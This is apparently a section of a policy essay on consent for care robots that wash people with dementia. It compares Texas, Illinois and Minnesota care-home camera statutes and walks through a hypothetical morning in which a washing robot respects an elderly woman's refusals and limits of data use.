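No American statute seems to deal with consent to a robot that washes people. The closest tested law is a group of state statutes that let residents and families put cameras in care-home rooms, mostly to detect neglect. They specify who may consent for someone with dementia and what happens if she objects. This section covers three of them. Texas passed its law in 2001, and it is set out in Texas Health and Safety Code's *Authorized Electronic Monitoring* (2023). The others are Minnesota Statutes' *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities* and the Illinois act, which Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act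 104-0494* will extend to assisted living on 1 January 2027.

| | Texas | Illinois | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident has capacity | Only she may request a camera, whatever a power of attorney provides | She must consent in writing | She must consent in writing |
| Resident lacks capacity | Her guardian or legal representative | Her guardian, or the first available person on a list of relatives and agents | Her guardian, health care agent or a person she has named in writing |
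| If she objects | The rules on who may request a camera don't mention it | Nobody but a guardian may consent for her | Nobody may consent for her |
| Roommate | Must agree, and may have the camera turned away or sound banned | Must agree, and may set conditions | Must agree, and may set conditions |
| Washing and dressing | Resident's side chooses when to cover the camera | Standard option to switch it off or block the picture | Standard option to switch it off or block the picture |

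Minnesota protects someone like Ruth best. The Minnesota Department of Health tells families that in most circumstances a representative may not consent to monitoring. Before Anna could consent as Ruth's representative, a medical professional would have to find that Ruth can't currently understand and appreciate what monitoring involves. Anna would then have to explain the device to Ruth, including who might see the recordings and that she can decline all recording, and ask whether she wants it. If Ruth refused by speech or gesture, Anna could not consent for her. If Ruth did not object, the form would record that, along with the date and who was present.

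Under this rule, a resident who is being mistreated may object to the camera that would prove it, and her daughter then can't install one. Similarly, if Ruth refuses a robot on one bad-tempered morning, that could rule out a machine she would have come to like. The Minnesota statute doesn't limit how often a family may ask, so a refusal need not be final, but the family can also keep asking until the resident gives in. A sensible limit for a home might be two attempts on different days, with someone from outside the family present at the second.

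Illinois requires a similar conversation in front of a staff member, but exempts court-appointed guardians with full powers. It also puts adult children low on its list of people who can consent, and one child can decide only with the written consent of all her siblings. If Anna had no power of attorney, a brother she hardly spoke to could block the camera.

Conditions that block the camera during bathing are hard to apply to a robot that needs its camera to wash Ruth. The Minnesota form has a better fit in its separate options to ban recording video and to ban broadcasting it. Ruth or whoever consents for her could let the robot use its camera to guide the flannel but forbid it to store or send anything.

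With narrow exceptions, Illinois and Minnesota both allow people to share recordings only to address concerns about the health, safety or welfare of residents. The wording suggests a particular problem, such as a bruise, rather than product development, though a maker might argue that better robots serve residents' welfare. If the rule applied to Ruth's robot, Anna probably could not share its recordings for training even if she wanted to.

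All three statutes cover care facilities, not private homes, so they don't apply to home care robots. Even in a care home, a robot might fall outside the Illinois act, which defines a camera as being in a fixed position. The robot could still come within the act if its microphone recorded sound. Penalties may also be mild. Minnesota can fine a facility up to $500 per violation if the facility fails to comply with a correction order.

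### Other people in the room

The camera laws let roommates veto a camera but only require notice to care workers. In the Texas Health and Safety Code, *Authorized Electronic Monitoring* (2019) requires a resident with a camera to have a sign at the door of her room, and *Notice at Entrance to Institution* requires institutions to warn people at the entrance that monitoring in residents' rooms is "not necessarily open and obvious". This difference is defensible, since a roommate has to undress in the room. If Ruth had a husband who shared her bedroom, his claim would be as strong as a roommate's, and his refusal should at least keep the cameras pointed away from his side of the bed.

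Neither Ruth nor Anna can consent for the aide. iRobot let one tester sign for a whole household, and makers of care robots shouldn't copy that. The aide can hardly refuse freely, so recording less of her is more useful than asking for her consent. While she is washing Ruth by hand, the robot can wait in the hall with its shutter closed. When she and the robot work together on a lift, she should know which sensors are on and who can use the data. Minnesota has a protection worth borrowing, which requires an employer that proposes to discipline a care worker over a recording to let her see it so that she can defend herself.

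Some visitors need privacy from the family. In September 2021 Berridge informally surveyed 42 investigators in Washington State who look into the abuse of vulnerable adults. Thirty-six had worried that a device might be recording their visits, and 31 did not know what to recommend when a person lacked the capacity to consent to monitoring. If Ruth's daughter controls a microphone in the room, an investigator can't ask Ruth whether her daughter hurts her. In Illinois and Minnesota, residents can have the device switched off for visits from an ombudsman, a lawyer or an intimate partner. Ruth's pause button could do the same at home if visitors may press it too and the robot keeps no recording of the visit.

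*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviewed 43 publications on social robots and listed consent under bystanders' privacy. That is reasonable for robots that talk, but when a robot washes people, the person being washed has the most at stake.

### One morning, from waking to wash

Suppose Ruth wakes at 06:40 with a wet pad, and the aide is due at 08:00. The robot is by the door with its shutter closed. It tells her it is the robot and asks if she would like help getting up. She answers "All right" and takes hold of the rail, which opens the shutter, but she has agreed only to get up.

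In the bathroom the robot tells her that her pad is wet and offers to change it. She lets it. It then offers her a wash now or one with the aide later. She doesn't answer, but she holds out her arm for the flannel, as she does on good mornings. This is good enough evidence that she is willing to have her arm washed, though it is not valid consent to a data processing agreement. Anna and the aide decided the rest when they agreed the care plan.

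The robot washes Ruth's arms and face without trouble. When the flannel reaches her thighs, she clamps her knees together and pushes the robot's hand. It stops, lays a towel across her lap and waits. After a minute it offers her the flannel so she can do that part herself. She looks at the wall. The robot has tried twice, so it doesn't try again. It helps her into her dressing gown and a chair, closes the shutter and logs "Washed face and arms. Declined the rest, 07:05." It doesn't alert Anna, because an hour's wait is unlikely to hurt someone who was only wet.

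The aide arrives at eight. The robot reports where Ruth stopped it, and the aide sends it into the hall. She makes tea, warms two towels and asks about the dog Ruth had as a girl. By half past eight Ruth is clean. The robot has sent no pictures because Anna left training switched off. Anna therefore never had to ask her mother whether the pictures could be used for training, which neither of them could have judged well.

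If the pad had been soiled, the robot would have rung the aide at 07:05, and she would have decided whether to come early.
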